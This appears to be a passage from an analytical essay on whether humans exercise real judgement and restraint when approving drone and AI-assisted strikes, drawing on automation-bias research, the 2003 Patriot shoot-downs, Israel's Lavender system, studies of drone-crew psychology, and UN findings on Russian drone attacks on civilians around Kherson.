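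Software from Swarmer, an American start-up, already leaves more of the attack to the drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group as one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets a zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video, and can abort the mission. The drones then decide among themselves which will strike and when, based on their distance from the target, remaining battery and bombs. "You set the target and they do the rest," said a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

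A crew of three with three drones should have time to examine each target, and a human is in the loop. But one order can authorise many explosions. The bombers continue until their software classifies the target as destroyed, so the software determines whether they drop another bomb. This is fairly harmless if the target is an empty truck. If the target is a group of soldiers, the first bomb may leave some too badly wounded to fight, and attacking them again would be unlawful.

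The operator can also transmit to the drones only once a minute, which makes them harder for the enemy to jam or locate. An order to abort may therefore be delayed by up to a minute, in which time someone could walk about 80 metres. Swarmer has tested its software with 25 drones and designed it for up to 690. If each message carried one approval, approving a separate target for each drone would take 25 minutes for 25 drones and eleven and a half hours for 690. An operator would instead approve targets in batches or let the software choose them, and either would mean less human judgement in each strike.

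Command posts face the same time pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used an AI-enabled system called Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, promising that humans will always decide what to shoot while AI turns hours or days of work into seconds. He can keep both promises if the software saves time on gathering and passing on information, but faster preparation produces more targets to judge. Shereshevsky imagines a process that used to find 100 targets a year and now finds 50 a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

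### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile flying towards it. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, and the battery's crew fired, killing both men on the plane. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the software. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

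On 2 April a Patriot battery killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to authorise firing. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The F/A-18's pilot was killed without real human approval, but a person had approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, so simply requiring someone to press a button would not have prevented both accidents. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions while Iraq fired far fewer missiles, so even a low rate of misidentification could produce a large share of false alarms. The Patriot crews still had reason to hurry, because an actual missile could have killed them.

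### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

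If that is accurate, approval amounted to pressing a button. Checking that a target is male removes women from the list, but not men the software has wrongly identified as militants. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on every name in about 39 days. That would have been a serious burden during a war, but possible for a large army.

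The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

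That explanation attributes the problem to the commanders, but the problem remains, because accepting less certain identifications means the software wrongly flags more people. In the worked example, if the software flagged 10 per cent of non-combatants instead of 5, only 16 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Other accounts describe a more careful process. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says military lawyers must sign off every target, whether a person or AI produced it, even if there are hundreds in a day. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal expert, told SIGNAL Media he had joined discussions where specialists weighed the intelligence, the risks and the legality of attacking a target that a system had found. He said commanders could disregard recommendations from Gospel, another Israeli targeting system.

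These accounts may all be partly true, since practice can differ between units and types of target. A legal review can also accept the claim that a man is a militant and examine only the planned strike. Without records of how long each check took and how often analysts said no, outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second approvals were.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some evidence supports training. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports a simulated flying experiment in which teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The West Point results are consistent with this. But Horowitz and Kahn's figures suggest that people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing, so a brief introduction could do harm. Crews probably need to practise with software that is sometimes wrong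 and learn where it goes wrong.

The same experiment found that two people working together were as likely as one to follow a wrong instruction or miss an event. A second reviewer is more likely to help if the two decide separately and have different evidence, such as the navigator's map at Borysivka.

More informative displays have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiment, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the study's abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But making soldiers more willing to approve AI-generated strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are justified. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The same research recommends designs that make people verify the answer independently.

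Showing uncertainty could help if the display shows the right number. In the worked example, a screen showing "95 per cent detection" would be accurate but badly misleading, because a reviewer needs to know that about 28 per cent of flags in this area are correct. That number depends on how many combatants are there, which the army may not know. The cadets paid attention to information about reliability and switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so a reassuring label can mislead careful people too.

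Delay has worked in at least one civilian setting. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion about food, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the ones that worked best, and soldiers would probably dislike them more. A 20-second wait does little harm when the target is a parked truck and the link is good, but it would have to come before the drone enters a jammed area.

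Asking for the person's own answer before showing the machine's suggestion takes less time than imposing a delay and may matter more. The aircraft and robot experiments both did this, so they may understate how much people defer when the suggestion comes first. The Bumblebee highlights targets on screen, so the pilot often sees the machine's suggestion on first looking at a target. Hiding the highlights for a few seconds would avoid this, but would also lose some of the targets that the pilot would miss without them.

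American purchasing rules do little to require such features. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares targeting AI with software that plans flight routes. A user can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. A targeting recommendation is probabilistic. Its user must also recognise when the software is outside the conditions it can handle, and needs real authority to override it. The Defense Department's standard documents for buying software do not clearly cover those needs.

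An army could test whether its drone crews exercise judgement when they approve targets. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that security staff are paying attention. Trainers could likewise add civilian vehicles with false military labels to recorded drone video, give crews the same few seconds they have in combat, and count how many of these false targets the crews reject. No drone maker or army appears to have published that figure.

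## Whether distance and safety from return fire weaken restraint

A crew that notices that a car labelled as military is actually civilian must still care enough to hold fire. Critics of remote warfare worry that people care less when they kill from far away and nobody is shooting back. They may mean that distance dulls the sense of killing a person, or that safety removes a risk that would otherwise make the killer hesitate. These two ideas are easy to confuse in the case of American drone crews, because a crew in Nevada attacking someone in Afghanistan was both distant and safe, but many other attackers are only one or the other.

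| Who attacks | Distance from the target | What they see of the target | Danger from the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier clearing a trench | A few metres | The person's face | Very high |
| Howitzer crew in Ukraine | Often more than 10 kilometres | Usually nothing directly | High |
| FPV pilot near the front | Several kilometres or more | Close video until impact or loss of the link | High |
| Bumblebee pilot working over the internet | Up to hundreds of kilometres | Close video until impact or loss of the link | Lower, but not zero |
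| American crew in Nevada, target in Afghanistan | About 12,000 kilometres | Detailed video from high up, often for hours | Almost none |

If distance weakens restraint, an FPV pilot should be less restrained than a soldier in a trench, even though both are in danger. If safety weakens restraint, the crew in Nevada should be less restrained than the FPV pilot, even when both can see the target equally well. Safety could weaken restraint because an attacker who risks nothing may strike on weaker evidence, but it could also strengthen restraint because an attacker who is not afraid can wait and look again.

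Safety from return fire could make crews more careful in each attack and also lead an army to attack more often. Suppose an army would have sent soldiers on 100 raids and killed the wrong person in 10 of them. With drones, it makes 300 strikes and kills the wrong person in 15. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but five more innocent people die because there are three times as many attacks.

### Whether killing gets easier with distance

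The best-known account is *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. He argued that most people strongly resist killing at close quarters, and that the resistance fades with distance. At the longest ranges, where killers cannot make out individual victims without instruments, he had found nobody who had refused to kill or been traumatised by killing. He also thought that a screen or a thermal sight makes killing feel unreal.

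Grossman relied heavily on *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the statistics needed to support this claim. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires Canadian officers filled in during the war and found little evidence of widespread failure to fire.

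Even if Marshall was right, his figure is weak evidence about distance. A rifleman may hold fire because he is frightened, cannot see a target or does not want to give away his position. Marshall also did not compare firing rates at different ranges. Grossman also had veterans' accounts, which make his claim plausible, but gunners and bomber crews differ from infantrymen in more than distance. They work in teams, and most never see the people they kill.

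Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are better evidence, because he deliberately varied the victim's distance from the volunteer. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man electric shocks, rising to 450 volts, whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram tried four distances, with 40 volunteers at each. When the victim was in another room and only pounded on the wall, 65 per cent of volunteers continued to 450 volts. When they could hear him protest, 62.5 per cent did. The share fell to 40 per cent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 per cent when volunteers had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

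None of Milgram's volunteers was in physical danger at any distance, so safety cannot explain the fall in obedience. A drone pilot can see the victim, as the volunteers in the same room could, but usually cannot hear him. Milgram's results do not show whether seeing or hearing the victim matters more.

The distance of the person giving orders mattered too. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about one volunteer in five went to the end. A drone pilot's commander may be watching the same video and talking to the pilot throughout, so the person giving orders can be much closer to the pilot than the victim is.

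Milgram's volunteers were supposed to believe that they were hurting an innocent man who wanted to stop. Gina Perry and colleagues later found in Milgram's records that people who doubted the shocks were real tended to give stronger ones. Soldiers mostly attack people who are trying to kill them or their comrades, and are trained and legally permitted to do so. Milgram's work is therefore better evidence about whether a pilot would obey an order to hit a civilian than about whether the pilot would hesitate over an armed soldier.

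Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues had participants operate a machine that appeared to kill ladybirds but did not. The university's press release, *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), describes the study as one of the first experiments on how distance affects a decision to take a life. Participants in the same room as the insects chose to kill fewer than those who worked remotely, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Whether the remote participants thought the machine was in another room or another state made no significant difference.

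If people respond the same way when the victims are human, a pilot in a cellar eight kilometres from the target is already about as detached as one in Nevada, and moving crews farther back would do little extra harm through distance alone. That assumption is very uncertain, because the participants had no enemy, no orders and no comrades to protect. The experiment could also have missed a small difference between being in another room and being in another state.

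Image quality may affect a drone pilot's restraint more than distance does. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, found that people behaved more selfishly towards others whose image a filter had blurred. The experiments did not involve violence, so they are only weak evidence of how a pilot might treat a man who appears as a blur on a thermal camera. They do suggest that a better camera could improve how the pilot regards the target as well as how accurately the pilot identifies him.

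### The "PlayStation" warning and the camera

The most famous phrase in the distance argument comes from a 2010 report by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Because drone operators work thousands of miles from the battlefield, through screens and an audio feed, he saw "a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing". He wanted states to train operators who had never faced the dangers of battle to respect the law of war. He gave no evidence of how often operators developed this mentality.

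In the same report, Alston raised a concern about drone crews' knowledge that critics quote less often. He had found in Afghanistan that even forces on the ground often misunderstood local practices and acted on faulty intelligence, and he thought a crew thousands of miles away might know still less. A pilot who cares a great deal about civilians can still mistake armed wedding guests for a patrol. Better training in the law would not correct that error, but advice from someone who knew the village might.

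American drone crews also watch people for long periods, which the comparison with a video game leaves out. In Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Jean Lin Otto, an epidemiologist who studied Air Force pilots, says drone pilots may stare at the same piece of ground for days. "They witness the carnage," she said, whereas pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as they can. Sanderlin's lecture slides, *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, report that 88 per cent of operators had watched live, uncensored video of targets dying and 54 per cent had witnessed civilian deaths.

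In some ways, a drone crew is closer to its victims than a bomber crew is. An FPV pilot usually watches for minutes instead of days, but flies right up to the target and may see a face before the video cuts out. If psychological distance is what matters, a camera could reduce it even as the aircraft's range increases the physical distance.

But a close view does not guarantee restraint. Some pilots have attacked civilians they could see clearly, while others have spared soldiers who surrendered. In *The War You Never Leave* (2025), an article on Military.com, former American operators describe watching people's routines for hours, then killing them and watching the aftermath. Michael Haas, a former senior airman, said that crews distanced themselves from their targets by giving them colourful names, and that he and his colleagues later struggled with numbness and guilt.

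### Distress among drone crews

Defenders of drone crews often cite post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as evidence that crews know they are killing people. Several studies, mostly of Americans, have measured PTSD or related conditions.

Otto and her colleague Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011. The drone pilots initially appeared to have 60 per cent more mental-health problems, as Time reported. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier problems. Before these adjustments, both groups had lower rates of such problems than the Air Force as a whole, according to Psychiatric News (2013).

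Medical records probably miss many cases, because a diagnosis can stop a pilot from flying. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, used an anonymous online survey instead. Of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with under 1 per cent in the medical records. Estimates for troops returning from deployment range from 10 to 18 per cent. About half of those invited did not answer, and nobody knows whether they were healthier or more troubled than those who did. Operators who had done the job for more than two years or worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria, so exhaustion may account for some of the distress.

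The US Army's drone operators also had relatively low rates of PTSD. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) examined records for 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. After adjustment for factors such as age, aptitude scores and time since combat, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34 per cent lower. Most Army drones of that period did not carry weapons, so many of these operators had watched killings but had not carried out any themselves.

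In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) surveyed 41 drone operators in Israel, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the levels that indicate a disorder. A survey this small could easily have missed a troubled minority.

These low PTSD rates don't give much support to either side of the argument. Fear for one's own life is a major cause of PTSD, so safe crews should have less of it even if killing affects them as deeply as it does anyone. A "PlayStation" mentality would also produce low rates, as Nelson and colleagues note, so the rates don't show whether crews feel the deaths keenly or not at all.

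Guilt would be a better measure than PTSD. In their review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that drone operators suffer chiefly from having violated their own morals, and that killing from complete safety may make them judge themselves more harshly. That is plausible, but the review is careless with numbers. It says 8.2 per cent of Nelson's drone operators developed PTSD, which is two and a half times the correct figure.

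A later survey of US Air Force drone crews came closer to measuring guilt. Operators who had more often felt partly responsible for the death or injury of bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. This suggests that many operators see the figures on the screen as people. But distress after a strike is weak evidence that an operator was careful before it, since someone may kill readily and then regret it for years.

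### The argument over killing without risk

The best-known objection to killing in safety is a moral one that does not depend on psychology. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, made it in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), three years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone to enemy fire. He began from the idea that most ordinary soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, since many are conscripts and few chose the war. They may kill each other because each threatens the other, so both sides are acting in a kind of self-defence.

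An army owes it to its soldiers to reduce the risks they face. But if it removes those risks entirely, the enemy's soldiers no longer threaten it, and it loses its justification for killing them. Kahn concluded that force without risk is closer to policing than to war. Police may use lethal force only against particular people because of what they are doing, never merely because they wear a uniform.

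The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou made a harsher case in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013). He argued that combat requires two sides that can hurt each other, and that drones replace it with a hunt in which one side can only run or hide. He also argued that drones make it easier to mistake civilians for fighters. Troops on the ground can often tell who is fighting because someone is shooting at them. An army that sends only drones has no soldiers there to be shot at, so it has to judge who is a fighter from how people look and behave.

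In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued that the crew's safety is a reason to use drones. He held that commanders must not order people to take potentially lethal risks without a good reason. A commander should therefore send a bomb-disposal robot if it works as well as a technician in a protective suit. By the same reasoning, an army must use drones in place of manned aircraft when they do the job equally well. This duty applies only if the army's cause is just and drones are no worse at telling fighters from civilians, so it would lapse if remote crews did show less restraint.

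Kahn's paradox has little force in Ukraine. A Russian soldier walking towards a Ukrainian trench cannot hurt the drone pilot watching him, but he threatens the infantry in the trench, and the pilot can kill him in their defence. The paradox has more force when one side has nobody within reach, as in some American strikes far from any battlefield. Even there, the law of war allows attacks on soldiers whether or not the attacker is in danger, just as it allows artillery and snipers to strike people who cannot hit back. Kahn could answer that he was questioning the moral basis of that rule, which cannot be defended by pointing out that the rule exists.

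Kahn and Chamayou were mainly asking whether riskless killing is justified, not whether safety makes crews less careful, so their objections could apply even to a very careful crew. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines would be more careful because a robot need not protect itself, and so need not shoot first when a target's identity is uncertain. Arkin was writing about autonomous weapons, but this reasoning also applies to a person flying a drone from a safe place. A soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb, while a drone pilot can wait for the car to stop and risk losing only the drone.

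Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers and marines who had seen a lot of combat or reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say they had mistreated civilians. The survey cannot prove that danger caused the mistreatment, because the troops in the worst fighting also met more hostile people. But the Patriot crew that mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile in 2003 is an example of what Arkin had in mind.

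Safety from return fire may do more harm among those who order strikes than among pilots. In his 2010 report, Alston was less worried about drone pilots' attitudes than about policymakers and commanders. He thought they would be tempted to stretch the rules on who may be killed and when, since drones let them kill without risking their own forces. A commander who must risk 12 soldiers on a raid will probably want good evidence that the target is there. If the only thing at risk is a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, the evidence may seem less important, and even a calm, accurate pilot may then carry out a strike that should never have been approved.

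### Whether safer weapons make war more likely

Some argue that leaders are less restrained about going to war when no troops are at risk, which could be true even if drone crews behaved perfectly. In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, expected drones to become cheaper and more common. More states might then be able to use force across borders in "relatively non-intrusive and sometimes non-attributable ways". He was partly concerned that a government might not have to admit to an attack, so drones could weaken public scrutiny as well as reduce the risk to troops.

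Some argue that voters in democracies dislike casualties among their own soldiers, so weapons that avoid those casualties make force more popular. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this in survey experiments described in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They gave Americans accounts of possible operations that differed in which forces took part. Support was higher for operations with drones than for those with ground troops. The difference between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller, which makes sense because American pilots already faced little danger from most of the groups the United States was bombing.

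Public support also depends on who gets hurt on the other side. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that Americans supported drone strikes less after reading criticism that the strikes broke international law, so removing the risk to troops does not remove every objection. But a survey measures reactions to a short text about an imaginary operation. Presidents also consider allies, retaliation and whether the attack will work, and they often act before the public hears of it.

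Drones can also make it easier for a government to avoid escalation. In the war games Erik Lin-Greenberg reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national-security professionals retaliated less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a piloted aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that about 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a crew had died, although the United States might not have sent a crew there at all.

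Drones most likely make small attacks more common and the loss of an aircraft less dangerous. The evidence is much weaker for large wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 troops, so its government was willing to put soldiers at risk.

### How safe drone pilots in Ukraine are

Many drone pilots in Ukraine work within easy reach of the people they attack. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* describes a "kill zone" extending up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. Most FPV crews have to work inside it. In about February 2026, Mykola Hrytsenko, a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Rubizh brigade, told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal that drone pilots had become Russia's number one target over the previous year. When the Russians find a launch site, they attack it, sometimes with aircraft. Crews now move every few days.

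Russia's Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies cuts supply routes and hunts Ukrainian drone teams up to ten kilometres behind the front, according to *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, an article on the Czech site Aktuálně.cz that draws on the Financial Times. The defence ministry set up the centre in August 2024. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that it grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026. The expansion has lowered the quality of its recruits. Dmytro, a Ukrainian drone pilot, explained that pilots, unlike drones, are not easy to replace. He said he used to attack from the relative safety of a bunker, but now he hides from Russian drones and, in an emergency, shoots at them with a rifle.

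Ukraine hunts Russian drone pilots in return. Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainians value killing a Russian drone operator more than destroying a tank. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found during an offensive called Operation Vivaldi (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). He also claimed that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply, but an opposing general has reason to say that whether or not it is true. Neither army appears to publish how many drone pilots it has lost, so outsiders can't tell whether the job is more dangerous than an infantryman's.

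These crews are therefore not fearless, but while a soldier in a trench fears the man in front of him, an FPV pilot mostly fears a different drone, which another crew may already be flying towards the cellar. The man on the pilot's screen usually cannot hurt the pilot, so sparing him does not put the pilot in immediate danger. Arkin's argument partly holds because the pilot need not shoot first.

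The danger can still make crews less careful over time. Radio transmissions help the enemy locate a crew, so the crew has a reason to finish quickly and switch off. Ukrainian units are also badly exhausted, according to Aktuálně.cz, while Rubicon has enough people to change its teams every five hours. Crews lose friends to the pilots they are hunting, and the American survey from Iraq suggests that anger weakens restraint. According to Sanderlin's slides, operators near the fighting face all the usual stress of combat and generally have less training than the crews of large drones.

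Most research on remote killing does not cover people in the position of Ukrainian drone pilots. The Americans in the Air Force studies went home after their shifts, and Milgram's volunteers could walk out. No study published by late 2026 appears to have measured how danger affects Ukrainian pilots' decisions to strike or hold fire.

### Moving the crews back

Schmidt told Gardels that the pressure to move operators farther from the battlefield was "already very real", and the Khartia Brigade's internet-controlled Bumblebees make this possible. If Rutchick's result applies to people, the extra distance alone would hardly affect restraint. A distant pilot would also be less frightened and better rested, and could take longer to assess a doubtful target. On that reasoning, moving crews back should improve restraint slightly, unless commanders respond by ordering attacks on weaker evidence.

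Drone operators are safer farther from the front, but they can still be hit. On 7 November 2026 Ukraine struck a base of the Russian drone unit Rubicon in occupied Berdyansk, 107 kilometres behind the front, and said it had killed specialists who trained other operators (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*, 2026). Vivdych's *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (2026) reports that another of the posts was in Russia's Bryansk region.

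The crews who launch Ukraine's long-range drones at Russian refineries live in near-total secrecy for the same reason. One crew member, a former marine called Denys, has not told even his parents what he does, according to Digi24's *Misiuni secrete, identități ascunse. Viața secretă a operatorilor ucraineni de drone*, which draws on interviews by the news agency AFP. Another, who goes by Voron, once belonged to a unit that hunted Russian long-range crews, and he expects the Russians to do everything possible to find at least one team like his.

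Ukraine could test whether safety weakens restraint, because some of its pilots now fly from dugouts while others fly the same type of drone from a distant city. A brigade could record how often each group called off an attack and how often the target later turned out to be wrong. It would have to give both groups similar targets, since commanders may be saving the hardest ones for the crews nearest the front.

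## What operators with a live view of the target have done

No brigade appears to have published such a comparison, so the best available evidence is what people have done when they could see the target, choose it and hold fire. Russian pilots with that much control have killed civilians on purpose in and around Kherson. American crews have killed civilians by mistake after watching them for hours, and some Ukrainian pilots have used their view of the target to take prisoners.

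### The attacks around Kherson

Kherson is a city on the right bank of the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine. Russian forces seized it in March 2022 and retreated across the river that November, as Meduza's *Hunted in Kherson* (2025) recounts. The river has been the front line there since. From July 2024, Russian crews on the left bank systematically attacked civilians on the right bank with small drones, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). The UN Human Rights Council set up the Commission, a panel of three independent experts, in 2022.

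Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the affected areas. They also examined more than 300 videos, most of them from Russian Telegram channels, and used the buildings and roads visible in 124 of them to work out where they were filmed. They found and interviewed some of the people in the videos. One was a 33-year-old man who had hidden under a tree in January 2025 while a drone hovered above him. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which wounded his leg in five places.

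This method gives good evidence of what the pilots could see, because the videos came from the drones' own cameras. It cannot show what share of all Russian drone attacks hit civilians, since the channels chose which videos to publish.

Most of the attacks took place in daylight. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. In October 2024, in the village of Veletenske, a drone hit an ambulance that had come for a wounded woman. A second ambulance arrived, and another drone set it on fire with the driver inside.

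The crews mostly used commercial quadcopters that drop explosives and return for reuse. A pilot with a working link can hover, keep watching or leave. A person therefore chose the target, approved the attack and could have stopped it, which is the most control that "human in the loop" implies.

In a separate investigation, Human Rights Watch analysed 83 videos and documented at least 45 deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects between June and December 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). It interviewed 59 people, and in eight cases video supported the witnesses' accounts, according to The New Times' *Human Rights Watch published a report on the hunting of civilians* (2025). *Hunted From Above* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) opens with the case of Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two. A drone followed her bicycle for nearly 300 metres before wounding her in the neck, leg and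 rib. The Commission describes an attack on a 23-year-old cyclist in the same area that month, very likely the same attack, so adding the two sets of cases together would probably count it twice.

Human Rights Watch says Russian forces appear to have acted "deliberately or recklessly", while the Commission says the evidence leaves no doubt about intent. A reckless pilot attacks without caring whether the person is a civilian. The Telegram posts support the Commission's stronger wording, at least for the people who wrote them. A July 2024 post about civilians in a "red zone" around the city said that "any movement is a target".

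In the incidents it investigated, the Commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. A defender of the pilots could say that soldiers in Ukraine often travel in ordinary cars, so a pilot might sincerely suspect one. But suspicion alone does not make an attack lawful, and it cannot explain attacks on people walking their dogs. The posts also declared every vehicle in the zone a legitimate target, so a pilot following that rule did not have to judge whether a particular vehicle was military.

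### The legal findings

In May 2025 the Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It found that the attacks' main purpose was to spread terror. It also found that publishing videos of people being killed and injured was a separate war crime, an outrage on personal dignity.

By October the investigators had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people out. One woman said she could no longer hang out her laundry because it would show that someone lived in the house.

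The drone units belonged to Russia's "Dnepr" Group of Forces under Colonel General Mikhail Teplinsky. In July 2025 he told the Russian defence minister about a control system that let his forces use drones "according to a unified plan" and keep track of them. Russian commanders therefore probably have records of which crews flew where. The Commission has identified individual operators, units and commanders whom a prosecutor could pursue, though its findings are not convictions.

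The Commission's chair, Erik Møse, said at the UN in September 2026 that civilian casualties from drone attacks near the front had risen, and that Russian media and forums were still publishing material that pointed to deliberate attacks (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026, for the Ukrainian site Babel). The Commission's main new findings that October were about other crimes, according to *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). The 2025 reports remain its fullest account of the short-range drone attacks.

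### How many civilians short-range drones have hit

The Commission investigates crimes, while the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, a separate UN body, counts civilian casualties every month, whether or not the attack was lawful. The Mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives the latest count, and UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives an earlier total.

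| Where the figure comes from | Area | Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian prosecutors, cited by the Commission | Kherson and Beryslav districts | June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | 146 | 1,405 |
| Human Rights Watch, as reported by The New Times | Kherson | 1 May to 16 December 2024 | At least 30 | 483 |
| Local authorities, cited by the Commission | Three regions along the Dnipro | July 2024 to October 2025 | Over 200 | Over 2,000 |
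| UN monitors | All areas they cover | February 2022 to April 2025 | At least 395 | 2,635 |
| UN monitors | All areas they cover | October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

The Commission did not make its own count, and the figures from Ukrainian officials come from one side in the war. The UN monitors' totals are better evidence, although they leave out casualties the monitors could not verify. At the October 2026 rate, short-range drones would kill more civilians in six months than they did in the first three years of the full-scale war. But they caused only 19 per cent of civilian casualties that month. Long-range missiles and drones, whose crews mostly have no live view of the target, caused 55 per cent.

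### Russia's answers and Ukrainian strikes

Russia says it does not target civilians. It does not recognise the Commission, and by September 2026 it had ignored 41 written appeals, some with detailed questions about the investigations. It has not given investigators an alternative account of any particular attack in a form they could check.

Russian officials also accuse Ukraine of the same crimes. At the start of 2026 Vladimir Saldo, whom Russia appointed to govern the occupied part of Kherson region, said three drones had struck a café and hotel in the seaside village of Khorly and killed 24 people. Saldo is a poor witness, since he has boasted of handing drones to Russian units on the river, but his claim may still be true. Kurdistan24's *At Least 20 Killed in Drone Attack on Russian-Held Area*, which reported the claim before Ukraine had commented, does not say whether anyone was watching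 through the drones' cameras.

The Commission tried to check such allegations but reached no conclusion, because Russia gave it no access and the former residents it could safely interview had not themselves seen drones attack civilian targets. The lack of a conclusion does not clear Ukraine. Of the short-range drone casualties that UN monitors had verified by April 2025, 11 per cent, or roughly 330 people, were in occupied territory. Those attacks struck public transport and clearly marked ambulances.

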